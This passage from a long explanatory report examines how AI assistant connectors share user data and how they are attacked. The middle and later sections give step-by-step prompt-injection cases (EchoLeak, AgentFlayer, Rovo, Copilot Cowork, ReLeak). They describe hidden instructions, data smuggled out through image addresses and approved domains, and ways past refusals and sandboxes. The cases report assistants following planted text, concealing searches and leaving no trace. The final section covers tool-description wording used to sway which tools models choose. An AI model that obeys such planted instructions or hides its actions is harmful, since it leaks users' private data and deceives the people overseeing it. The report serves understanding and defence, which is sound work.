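According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app may receive relevant content from the conversation. If the user has switched on Memory, which carries information from one conversation to another, the app may also receive relevant memories. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the design app Canva for a business flyer, and Canva may learn from memory that the business walks dogs, although the user didn't mention this in the request.

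The app may also get the user's IP address, device or browser information, and language, region or time-zone settings. It may get an approximate location, which can include the city, a rough latitude and longitude, and a postal code that ChatGPT derives from the IP address. The app can get a more precise location only if the user turns on a separate feature. Not every app receives all of this data.

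The host attaches some of these details to the tool call, separately from the arguments the model writes. OpenAI's developer reference lists a coarse location and a description of the user's device or browser, along with anonymised identifiers for the user, the conversation and, where there is one, the organisation. The user identifier is meant for rate limits and identification, and the conversation identifier for linking calls within one conversation. The user identifier would also let the small search company tell which of its thousands of queries came from the same person, and the mosaic effect depends on linking queries in this way.

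OpenAI's security whitepaper states that an app has no standing access to a user's memories and receives only what is in the specific request. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* tell developers to ask for the minimum data a task needs. They rule out requests for the full conversation history, fields that collect context "just in case", and attempts to reconstruct the chat. OpenAI's terms for apps allow developers to use and store requests only as needed to answer them or to comply with the law.

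These rules apply to developers, and OpenAI can't see everything developers do on their own computers. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites audits of GPT Actions, an earlier system that linked custom versions of ChatGPT to outside services. Only 5.8% of Actions disclosed in their privacy policies what data they collected.

The plugin guidelines also apply only to plugins in OpenAI's directory. The manager added the search service by its address, so nobody at OpenAI had to check what its tools ask for. The whitepaper advises organisations to treat anything they send to a custom server as shared externally. An agreement with OpenAI to keep an organisation's data in a particular region doesn't cover data sent to a custom server.

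### Web searches, memory and training

An assistant can pass data it retrieves from an app to other services. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use information from apps to write web search queries, so a phrase from the recovery plan could reach a search provider that has no connection to the cloud drive. Some connected sources restrict web access to prevent this.

ChatGPT may also save information from an app in Memory, unless the source or the type of task blocks it. It can then include relevant memories in later requests, so a fact from the drive could reach a design app months later, even if the manager had not yet installed that app when the assistant read the file. OpenAI describes each of these steps separately, and a user who reads only the drive's consent screen cannot foresee the combination.

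ChatGPT can use data from connected apps to suggest prompts before the user types anything, though users can turn these suggestions off.

By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on app data from Business, Enterprise or Edu customers. It may train on app data from personal plans if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, though some apps have further restrictions.

Google's apps are one such case. OpenAI states that it does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, even with the setting on. It makes exceptions for conversations that users submit as feedback, data they paste or upload themselves, and data that appears in ChatGPT's response. The last exception is broad enough that if a user on a personal plan asks for a summary of an email, OpenAI may train on the summary, though not on the email itself. OpenAI makes the same promise, with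 the same exceptions, about using Google data for advertising. Turning the setting off keeps app data out of training even where it appears in the conversation.

Anthropic's stated practice is broadly similar. It collects the parameters, data and responses of tool calls, so it holds both what Claude sent and what came back. It doesn't train on this data from Team and Enterprise customers, and it says it trains on consumers' data only if they explicitly opt in. Its terms for connector developers give it no right to train on data from their servers, so when a consumer opts in, permission to train on that data presumably comes from the consumer.

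Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may request more access than a connector needs. Claude normally requests the scopes that the connector lists as required. If the connector lists none, Claude requests the scopes that the connector's sign-in server publishes, which may be broader than necessary.

### Spill from one connector to another

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether data from one connector would turn up at another, as he describes in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He used ChatGPT's deep research mode, in which the model works on its own for ten minutes or more. He connected the issue tracker Linear and his own server, Remote Matrix, which logged everything it received. Then he asked for a table of all open issues with their status, which is almost the same as the project manager's request.

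ChatGPT first asked the user whether it should search both Linear and Remote Matrix, a server with no connection to Linear. During the research, it sent details from the Linear tickets to Remote Matrix. One query combined the name of a live service with login credentials that had appeared in a separate ticket. Remote Matrix offered only search and fetch, the only tools OpenAI allowed on custom servers at the time, but search alone was enough to send the data out.

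But Rehberger had planted instructions to make a leak more likely. He put some in Linear tickets and some in the tool description of his own server, including one that made ChatGPT write its queries in the voice of a caveman. ChatGPT also followed an old test instruction he had left in a ticket and started looking for a Slack tool to post a message with. The test shows that nothing in ChatGPT kept data from one connector out of queries to another. It doesn't show how often this happens without planted text, because Rehberger reports no such run. Other work studies deliberate theft by this route.

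His post separately argues that ordinary queries leak data too, because the agent may use what it finds in one source to search the next. OpenAI's documentation already allowed for this with web search, which used both Bing and Shopify at the time. Later results from *MosaicLeaks* and PrivacyBench support the argument, although neither tested ChatGPT with two live connectors.

By June 2026, according to OpenAI's whitepaper, Enterprise administrators could set rules for what a model may put into a tool's fields, such as allowing an email tool to write only to addresses within the company. Such rules suit fields with predictable contents. A search query is free text, so it is much harder to write a rule that allows an error code but blocks a customer's name. OpenAI had also added monitoring of tool calls on custom servers. But custom servers could now offer tools that make changes, whereas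 Rehberger's could only search and fetch.

Users still choose which connectors are on together. If the drive is on, the manager's decision to turn on the search service also affects the confidential files, though the manager may see it as a separate decision about a harmless reference tool.

### AI services behind the connector

The company that runs a connector may also pass the data on. In *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and their 7,517 tools, and judged that 189 connectors (39%) had tools likely to call a second AI service. These tools generate images or text, search by meaning, summarise documents or transcribe speech, all of which usually require an AI model.

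One of Zoom's five tools lets Claude search meetings in ordinary language. PromptArmor points out that if Claude puts sensitive data into a search, Zoom may send it to any of twelve AI subprocessors (companies that process data on Zoom's behalf), using ten families of models. Zoom already has the meeting recordings, and its customers may have accepted these subprocessors when they signed up. But the search query is new data, and Claude could have written it from a document that was never in Zoom.

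The 39% is the share of connectors with at least one flagged tool. Of all the tools, 386 were flagged, or about 5%. PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, inferred the use of external AI from what the tools do and doesn't report observing any data reach a second service. The headline describes connectors that "call" external AI, but the text mostly uses "appear" and "may". A company could also run its own model for search or summaries, in which case the data would stay with that company.

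Even if half of the flagged connectors used their own models, about one in five connectors would still pass data to a company the user didn't choose. Neither the host nor the user can see this transfer from the tool call, which ends at the connector's server.

### Work data in a personal account

Sometimes a connector sends data to the wrong account at the right company. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* describes an employee who has a work Slack account and a personal Claude account. The employee opens Claude in the wrong browser profile, adds the Slack connector and approves the usual consent screen, which lets the personal Claude account read the employer's Slack.

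The consent screen looks the same whichever Claude account the employee is using. Anthropic's servers connect to Slack under a single identity for all Claude users, so Slack can tell that the request comes from Claude but not which Claude account it is for. Slack therefore can't warn an employee who is connecting the wrong account. This mistake is less likely in the desktop app, which requires the Claude account in the browser to match the one in the app, though an employee can still connect the wrong account on purpose.

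In Nissenbaum's framework, almost everything about this flow is normal, but the terms governing the data change. The employee is allowed to read the messages, and Anthropic may well process them under the company's own contract. That contract may rule out training, but it doesn't cover a personal account, where the employee's own settings apply. The personal account may also have other connectors that the company has never reviewed. Bold Security, which sells software that detects such connections, describes the problem as a consequence of the design, not a bug.

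As a partial remedy, OpenAI lets an Enterprise organisation request a restriction on accounts that use its email domain. ChatGPT then checks the domain when somebody tries to connect an account, such as a work SharePoint account, and refuses if the person is in a personal workspace. According to OpenAI, the restriction covers only supported apps and doesn't disconnect existing connections, so the organisation still has to find any that were made earlier.

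### What disconnecting leaves behind

When a user disconnects a connector, Anthropic immediately removes Claude's access and deletes the stored keys. Users can also revoke access in the connected service's own settings.

OpenAI warns that disconnecting an app doesn't automatically delete chats, saved files or memories that contain its data. Deleting a memory or a conversation doesn't disconnect the app either, so the app could supply the same information again. To remove everything, the manager would have to disconnect the drive and separately delete the relevant chats, saved files and memories. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's identity or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

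Bold Security's employee is a harder case because the company can close the Slack account when that person leaves, but the chat history stays in the personal Claude account, accessible on every device where the employee signs in.

Outside services follow their own policies for keeping the data they receive. OpenAI doesn't control how long the developer of a custom server stores a query, and disconnecting the server doesn't delete the queries that the model has already sent.

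The user's employer may also have a copy. In eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorised administrators can export logs that include the requests ChatGPT sent to an app and information about the responses. According to the whitepaper, OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, but an organisation can keep its exports for as long as it likes.

### Who gets what in the status report

The table lists, in order, the data flows that can occur when ChatGPT handles the manager's request. Some depend on a setting or on how the model words a query, so a single report might involve only the first few.

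| Recipient | What it gets | Would the manager expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as the assistant's provider | The request, every tool call and reply, and the finished report | Yes, but perhaps not the use of parts of it for memory or, on a personal plan, for training |
| The issue tracker | Search terms, approximate location, and identifiers for the user and conversation | Yes for the search terms, less so for the location |
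| The cloud drive | The same, with search terms that may come from a customer's issue | Mostly, since the team already keeps its files there |
| The small search service | The error code, any details the model adds from the tracker or drive, approximate location, and identifiers that link its queries | Yes for the error code, no for a customer's name or a line from the recovery plan |
| The web search provider | Queries that may draw on the tracker and the drive | Yes for a general search, no for one that contains internal details |
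| An AI service behind one of the connectors, if there is one | The query and whatever content the connector's maker passes on | Probably not |
| The employer's administrators, on some plans | Logs of requests to the connectors and their responses | Only if the employer has explained this |
| Other apps the manager uses later | Facts from the tracker or drive that ChatGPT saved in Memory and considers relevant | No |
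| The people who read the report | Anything the model included, whether or not they needed it | Yes, if the manager checks the report before sending it |

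## How text in a retrieved document can trigger actions and leak data

An assistant can leak data because the model mistakenly sends a search company more information than it needs, but an attacker can also cause a leak on purpose. The customer who reported issue 398 can write anything in the issue's comment field, and the assistant will probably read it when the project manager asks for a status report. If the customer writes an instruction to find contracts in the cloud drive and put their contents into a web request, the model may follow it, even though the manager only asked for a report.

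### Why a model follows instructions in a document

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Its developer then trains it to be useful, largely by rewarding responses that carry out requests. This teaches the model that it should usually act on text phrased as an instruction.

Useful work often depends on instructions in documents, even though the model would ideally act only on instructions from the user and the provider. The team's recovery plan might say that status reports should list problems affecting customers first, and the manager would want the assistant to do that. A comment that tells the assistant to check the drive for related contracts looks much the same. To treat the two differently, the model has to work out who wrote each instruction and whether the manager would agree with it.

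Simon Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models can't reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on where it came from. Nothing in the token sequence settles how much weight it should get, and the markers around a tool's reply don't help when the reply mixes a colleague's text with a stranger's.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website is vulnerable to SQL injection if it builds database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type, because a visitor can then type part of a command and change what the database does. Programmers can prevent this by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from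 other text.

The same planted text can work in one run and fail in the next, because models generate text partly at random. Developers train models to ignore planted text, which lowers its chance of success. But attackers can rephrase it and try again, since an email costs almost nothing to send.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that data theft becomes possible when an assistant combines three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

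- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, through which an attacker can give instructions
- a way to send information out

A single connector can expose an assistant to untrusted text, give it access to private data and provide a way to leak that data. Willison's 2025 example is GitHub's official MCP server. It could read issues in public projects, where anyone can file one, access the user's private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code to the attacker.

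PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* looks at common connectors in a similar way. The table gives a selection.

| Connected service | Private data | Text that outsiders can write | What the model may be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Contracts, passwords, legal letters | Any incoming message or attachment | Send, forward and delete email |
| Calendar | Attendees, agendas, attached documents | Invitations from anyone | Create and cancel events, answer invitations |
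| Shared document library | Internal files and sites | Files and pages from external guests | Delete files, create sharing links, change permissions |
| Team chat | Internal channels and direct messages | Messages in channels shared with other organisations | Send messages, edit or delete earlier ones |
| Code host | Company code, security advisories | Issues and comments from outside contributors | Change files, merge code |
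| Issue tracker | Product plans, security tickets | Customers' tickets and comments | Create and edit issues, change their status |
| Customer database | Contact details, contract terms | Web forms and customers' emails | Create and change records |

Every service in the table can hold both private data and text from outsiders. They differ more in how easily data can get out. An assistant with access to a mailbox can email data to any address, whereas data it writes into an issue reaches an attacker only if the attacker can read that issue.

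Connectors can also combine to create the conditions for a leak. PromptArmor describes an assistant connected to Confluence, where a company keeps internal articles, and to Zendesk, where it answers customers' support tickets. A customer could file a ticket whose text makes the model look up a confidential article and post it as the reply. The leak uses the assistant's ability to write to customers, which is why the company connected Zendesk.

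Functions built into the host also count toward the three conditions. Web search brings in text that anyone could have written, and every page the assistant opens sends a request to somebody's server. In a host with web search, a connector that only reads private files may therefore be enough to meet all three conditions. The project manager's setup meets them with the tracker, the drive and web search, even without the small search service.

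Data theft is possible when these three conditions hold, but an attack succeeds only if several further steps all work.

### Getting planted text into the context

An attacker first needs a way to place text where the assistant will read it. If the assistant is connected to a mailbox, the user's email address is enough. Text can also move from outside a company into an internal system without anyone checking it. For example, many companies automatically turn support emails into tickets in the issue tracker Jira. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* recounts how the security company Zenity Labs used this route in 2025 against the programming assistant Cursor. When a developer asked Cursor about such a ticket, Cursor read text from a stranger's email.

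A person who opens the document may not notice the malicious instructions. Attackers have used white or extremely small type, which the host extracts with the rest of the text.

In response to Zenity Labs, Cursor said users should connect only to servers with trusted content. This would stop the attack at its first step, but Willison doubts that it is practical because attackers have so many ways to insert text. If the project manager followed this advice, the report on customers' problems could not draw on anything the customers wrote.

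The assistant then has to retrieve the text. This happens at once if the user uploads the file, but a planted email stays in the mailbox until an ordinary request leads the assistant to retrieve it. In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used such an email. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that the user asked about earnings reports and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email together with real company data. The security company Checkmarx notes that attackers can make retrieval more likely by covering many topics.

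Broad requests make retrieval more likely. The manager asked about all open issues, so the assistant will almost certainly read the comments on issue 398. It might never read them if asked only about issue 412. A host could leave messages from unknown senders out of its searches, but then it would also miss the first email from a new customer.

### When the model changes course

For the attack to work, the model has to act on the planted text, not just report it. Attackers usually supply a reason that fits the task, such as a formatting step or a check the job supposedly requires. In the attack on Cursor, the text referred to a login key by a harmless name, because models like Claude often refuse explicit requests to steal one.

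The attack fails at this stage if the model ignores the instructions or the host filters them out beforehand. Microsoft has a filter for this purpose, but EchoLeak got past it. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) dates the bypass to January 2025, five months before the disclosure.

Willison considers even a 99% success rate a failing grade for defences against planted instructions, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That is right for a determined attacker who can make many attempts, but a filter that stops nearly all planted emails is still worth having for someone who receives one a year.

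A model that follows planted instructions can still complete the user's task. A manager who receives the status report they asked for has little reason to check whether the model did anything else.

### Reaching other data

Sometimes the private data is already in the context because the user's request called for it. Otherwise the model has to make more tool calls to fetch it. These calls use the user's own access, so the drive receives valid requests from an authorised account and would normally grant them.

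The attack fails here if the drive isn't connected or if the account can't open the files the attacker wants. Blocking one tool may not be enough. Google's programming tool Antigravity stopped its model from opening a file of login keys with the usual file-reading tools. In a demonstration PromptArmor published in November 2025, the model got around this restriction by reading the file with a general command-line tool.

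### Getting the data out

A sink is any step through which information can leave, such as sending an email or loading an image. To display an image from the web, an app requests it from a server, and the server's owner can record the requested address. If the model has written private data into that address, the owner receives it with the request, even if the image looks ordinary. Data can leak the same way when the app opens a web page or the user clicks a link.

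To prevent data leaks, hosts restrict which addresses an assistant can use, but this fails if the attacker can receive data at an approved address. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that the email app Superhuman would send the contents of dozens of messages to an attacker's Google Form when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. The app allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts forms that anyone can create. Superhuman fixed the problem.

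Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Claude therefore couldn't write data into an address of its own, but it could still leak data through the links it chose to open. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that led Claude through a series of links. The order in which Claude opened them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

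Of the three conditions, Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest to remove, and most of the fixes he has collected remove it. After such a fix, the planted text can still reach the model and change what it does, so an attacker who finds another way to send data out can reuse the earlier steps of the attack.

### AgentFlayer

In 2025, Zenity Labs demonstrated AgentFlayer, an early attack on ChatGPT's connectors. In the demonstration, the user uploaded a document from an untrusted source and asked for a summary. The document contained hidden text in tiny white type.

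The hidden text described the user as a developer who didn't really need a summary but urgently needed API keys, the passwords programs use to log in to services. It instructed ChatGPT to search the connected Google Drive for the keys, put them into the address of an image and not mention the search. Zenity Labs found that the story helped, because ChatGPT tends to avoid handling sensitive information of this kind.

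The first attempt failed at the last step, when ChatGPT rejected the address of the researchers' server. OpenAI already knew that images could leak data, and ChatGPT checked each image's address before loading it. The researchers then moved the image to a large cloud storage service whose addresses ChatGPT accepted. The service lets customers log requests for their files, including any data in the address. ChatGPT loaded the image, and the keys appeared in the researchers' log.

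The user had approved the connection to Google Drive, but had asked only for a summary of a different document, which didn't require searching the drive. Zenity Labs concludes that the same attack could reach any other source connected to ChatGPT, such as GitHub or SharePoint. This is plausible because the image could send out data from any source, but Zenity Labs demonstrated the attack only on Google Drive and didn't measure how often it succeeded.

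OpenAI mitigated the problem after the disclosure, according to *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The entry doesn't describe the mitigation. Zenity Labs mentions no real victims.

Researchers call AgentFlayer a "zero-click" attack because the user doesn't have to click anything after uploading the file. Users can lower this risk by being careful about what they upload, but they have much less control over what arrives in their mailbox.

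### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is Atlassian's AI agent. It works across the company's Jira and Confluence products and can also use connectors to other services. In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 2026), PromptArmor tested Rovo with a request much like the project manager's. The user uploaded a guide to managing a backlog of tasks and asked Rovo to organise the team's Jira tickets.

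Hidden text in the guide made Rovo collect Jira tickets and Confluence documents and add their contents to the address of an attacker's website. Rovo then opened that address without asking the user for approval, using its tool for retrieving web pages, which had no protection against addresses the agent had put together itself. PromptArmor found that Rovo also displayed images from the web, which would have given an attacker another way to leak data.

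The attack still worked when an administrator turned off web search for the whole organisation. That setting removed Rovo's ability to search but left the tool for opening web pages available.

A user who reopened the conversation later saw sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the leak. PromptArmor names no real victims, but without that trace, users would have had trouble discovering that their data had leaked.

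PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and opened a case, but then did not answer more than two months of follow-ups. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

### Microsoft Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that can work with a user's email, chats and files. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how the agent could leak files through a message to the user's own account.

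The user had uploaded a skill found online and asked Cowork to review the week's work. Five of the skill's 81 lines were malicious. They made Cowork collect links that let anyone who had them download the user's files. Cowork then posted a summary to the user in Microsoft Teams, with the links hidden in the addresses of external images. When the user opened the message, Teams loaded the images, which sent the links to the attacker. The files in the demonstration included financial and personal data.

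According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but in practice it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. Teams can disclose data when it displays such a message, even though sending a note to oneself seems safe. Cowork's activity log listed the Teams action but never showed the message's malicious content.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, because an attack that works 70% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in six. The default setting switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor repeated the attack with Opus 4.7 selected directly, the model searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

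The planted text in this test was in a skill, which consists of instructions that the model is supposed to follow, so malicious lines fit in more easily than they would in a customer's comment. PromptArmor says the attack could start from other sources, such as a connected MCP server, but its reported trials used a skill.

PromptArmor describes the problem as a risk of the product's design and does not report a fix or any real victims. Administrators could block downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but users could then not open the affected files in apps such as Word. PromptArmor found a separate flaw that let an attacker send commands to Cowork's isolated workspace. According to *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it.

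People may also schedule a weekly review, in which case the planted instructions could take effect again every week, with nobody there to stop them.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks published *ReLeak*, which describes three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers came from the team that disclosed EchoLeak the year before at Aim Security, which Cato has since bought.

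All three attacks began with an email that the user never opened. As Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains, Copilot retrieved the email when the user next asked an ordinary question about work, and then followed its hidden instructions. Confidential data available to Copilot could leave in three ways:

- Copilot put the data into an image's address, and Microsoft's search service Bing passed it on when it fetched the image.
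- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing later opened the link.
- Copilot ran code in a workspace that should have had no network access, and the code sent the data directly to an outside server.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the one in the code workspace on 17 September, the one involving saved documents on 11 November and the one involving images on 15 November. The last two fixes therefore took at least 83 days. They are on Microsoft's servers, so customers don't have to install anything.

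Cato knows of no real-world attacks, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also reports. This is only moderately reassuring. In the first two ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's own services made the final request, so a company monitoring its own network would probably not have noticed the data leaving. Microsoft is in a better position to check for such attacks.

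Cato Networks (2025) wrote that, to its knowledge, neither an administrator's settings nor the user's behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak. It knew of no affected customers at the time.

Microsoft's filter for planted instructions failed against all three ReLeak attacks, more than a year after EchoLeak had bypassed it. By then Copilot could also save documents and run code, and each new function added another way for data to leak. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made".

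Microsoft runs Copilot and the mail and file services it reads, so it could change every part of the system involved. Users who combine connectors from several makers don't have that advantage. The host still carries out every tool call and can refuse it, so Willison goes too far when he says that vendors can do nothing to protect these users. But the maker of the small search service can't fix a weakness in the cloud drive, and neither company knows which other connectors the manager uses.

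### Messages sent and files altered

Blocking the channels through which data can leave prevents leaks, but planted text can still cause other damage. For example, an attacker can get a file deleted without receiving any data back if the assistant reads the planted text and has a tool that can delete files.

Most of the actions in PromptArmor's list could cause harm on their own. An assistant could cancel meetings, delete emails or alter customer records. With access to a code host, it might merge a faulty change into software that other people use. In the project manager's tracker, it could mark issue 412 as resolved. It would then leave that issue out of the status report, because the manager asked only about open issues.

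Some actions also leak data indirectly. If an assistant can change who has access to a document, planted text could make it invite the attacker, who can then read the document without the assistant sending its contents. Willison describes an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and delete the originals. The attacker could use those messages to take over accounts that were never connected to the assistant, and the user would be less likely to notice because the originals had been deleted.

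A message from the assistant can also mislead other people, because it comes from the user's account. A colleague who gets a request from the manager to share a file has little reason to suspect that a customer's comment prompted it. If the colleague's assistant reads the message too, it may follow any instructions planted there.

PromptArmor's list describes what connectors can do, not attacks that have occurred. Researchers have mostly demonstrated data theft, perhaps because a log of stolen data is convincing evidence. But several of their attacks also depended on actions. Invariant's poisoned tool description made an assistant send email to the wrong person, and Copilot Cowork had to post a Teams message before any links could leak.

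Some of this damage can be undone if somebody notices it. The manager can reopen an issue, and many services keep deleted files for a while, but a sent message can't be taken back.

Limiting a connector to reading removes most but not all of these risks. PromptArmor points out that some connectors described as read-only still download email attachments for the model to read. An attachment can contain malware that targets the program opening it, and such an attack does not depend on whether the model follows any instructions.

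## How connected content changes answers, tool choice and memory

A connector can change an assistant's answer even when no files are deleted and no data reaches an attacker. If the search service returns a wrong article about error E-1107, the project manager's status report may repeat the mistake, and the record of tool calls will show only an ordinary search. Text from a connector can also affect which service the assistant uses and what it remembers in later conversations.

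### Slanted documents without instructions

Suppose a software vendor claims in an article that only its paid upgrade fixes error E-1107. The article contains no instructions to the model, so a filter for planted instructions would not flag it. The manager may then read in the report that the team needs to buy the upgrade.

The model reads only the articles that the search tool returns. Search tools mostly rank documents by how well they match the query in wording or meaning, which is a poor guide to whether they are true. A vendor's article with the user's error code in the title and an answer in the first paragraph may well rank above a forum thread in which engineers slowly work out the real cause. One company could also have written most of the results.

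How the model uses the article depends partly on what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a conflict between retrieved text and parametric knowledge as a comparison between two scores, one for how strongly the text supports its answer and one for how strongly training supports a different answer. In this account, the model gives the answer with the higher score. The scores come from running the model on the same question with and without the retrieved text. Retrieval can override correct knowledge or reinforce outdated knowledge.

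When a model is given text that conflicts with what it learned in training, it does not consistently favour either one. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) reports that models sometimes favour their training. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes errors in both directions, with models blindly following misleading text or wrongly falling back on their training. It reports that extra training, partly on debates between several AI agents, made models better at resisting misleading text. No single rate describes how often models follow a false document, because the outcome varies with the model and the question.

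Often the model has no other information to check a source against. Its training data doesn't cover issue 412, so if a colleague has marked the issue "nearly fixed" to avoid an awkward conversation, the model's report will probably repeat that. A human assistant might know that this colleague is always optimistic, but the model would need a second source that disagrees, such as a customer's complaint from the same morning, and would still have to determine which one is correct.

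### Connectors the user did not name

When an assistant picks its own sources, it also chooses whose account of the facts it reads. In April 2026 Anthropic extended Claude's connectors from work tools to consumer services such as Uber Eats, Booking.com and Instacart. Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* explains that Claude now brings up these services when they suit the conversation. Once a user connects a service, it is available in every conversation.

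A user who asks about a weekend hike may get trails from AllTrails without naming the app. Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps* states that Claude also draws on memory, so if the user once mentioned having a dog, the search can default to dog-friendly routes. This is convenient, but the user may not realise that the list leaves out other trails.

If two connected apps could help, Claude is supposed to show both and let the user choose. This prevents all the requests from going to one app without the user's knowledge. But Claude still has to select which apps are relevant and which to show first, and its information about them comes largely from text their makers supplied.

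Users don't see every choice in this way. In the status report, both the small search service and the built-in web search could look up error E-1107, and the model would probably just pick one.

### How wording wins tool calls

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much a tool's maker can influence which tool a model chooses. They gave models two identical tools and added a sentence or an example to the description of one. They ran every request with the tools listed in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first one. The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool and the original. A model could use both, so the two percentages can add up to more than 100%.

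| Addition to one tool's description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective, with a request to call it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claim to be actively maintained | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| "Developed by Google" | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
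| An example of how to use the tool | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |

When several edits to a tool's description were combined, both models used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original. The claims in the description did not have to be true. Users in this test would have lost little, since the tools were identical and the models completed about as many requests as before. In a real market, the tool with the boastful description might be worse.

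Both models are now old, but newer ones also favor some tools over others. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models in August and September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, changing one part of a tool's entry at a time. Changes to the input schema, which is meant to specify how to call a tool the model has already chosen, had the largest and most consistent effects on which tool a model chose.

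In one comparison, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. One tool used `to`. Models chose the other tool in 1% to 10% of trials when its field was named `recipient_id`, and in 35% to 51% when it was named `receiver`. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` sounds like a field for an identification number. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same description of the field.

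The order in which tools were listed also affected the models' choices. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one listed in at least 92% of trials. But when the task was to copy somebody in on an email and only one tool could do that, every model chose it, even when it was listed second. Wording and order had the most influence when the tools were equally suitable. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum and never ran the tools, so an assistant that reasons before acting might choose differently.

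A server's maker can gain calls without exaggerating in its description. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took ten groups of five real servers, each group made up of servers that did the same job, and rewrote one description per group to be accurate, complete and clear about when to use the tool. Across 1,000 requests, GPT-4o mini chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, while an even split would give 20%. The gain from rewriting is uncertain because the study compared that share with an even split, not with the same server's share before the rewrite.

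Different assistants may favour the same services. *BiasBusters* (2025) compared how several models chose among equivalent services and found that most, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, tended to favour and avoid the same ones. If a maker's wording leads one assistant to choose its service, the same wording has a fair chance of working on others.

### What providers allow, and what they say about payment

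OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* tells developers to treat a tool's name and description "like product copy" and to test which requests trigger the tool. This is reasonable advice for making a tool useful, and it also teaches developers how to get an assistant to choose their tool over competing ones.

OpenAI's plugin guidelines forbid tool names such as `best` or `official` and text that tries to make the model prefer one plugin over another. The most effective sentence in the 2025 experiment would break these rules. Anthropic's directory policy likewise bars connectors from interfering with Claude's use of other tools. But neither company can easily forbid a well-chosen field name, and their policies don't cover the manager's search service, which isn't in a directory.

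Anthropic says that Claude has no advertising or sponsored rankings, that a directory listing is free, and that Anthropic doesn't recommend one connector over another. Its directory policy excludes connectors that serve advertisements or paid product placements, unless Anthropic has given written permission.

ChatGPT shows ads on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI states that it labels these ads, keeps them visually separate and doesn't let them influence answers. According to its help page on ads, advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" a response. OpenAI's rules forbid plugins from serving ads, though plugins that prove useful and popular may qualify for proactive suggestions.

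Users can mistake an unpaid suggestion for an ad. In December 2025, OpenAI switched off a kind of app suggestion in ChatGPT after complaints that it looked like advertising. TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* quotes Mark Chen, the company's research chief, as saying "we fell short".

The market research firm EMARKETER argues in *AI shopping splits into 2 paths* that OpenAI's more commercial approach makes it more likely that payment will one day affect ranking. The article offers no evidence that this has happened. The sums involved may still be small, since only 7.2% of US digital shoppers in a March 2026 survey said they regularly used AI shopping tools.

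### Long lists of tools

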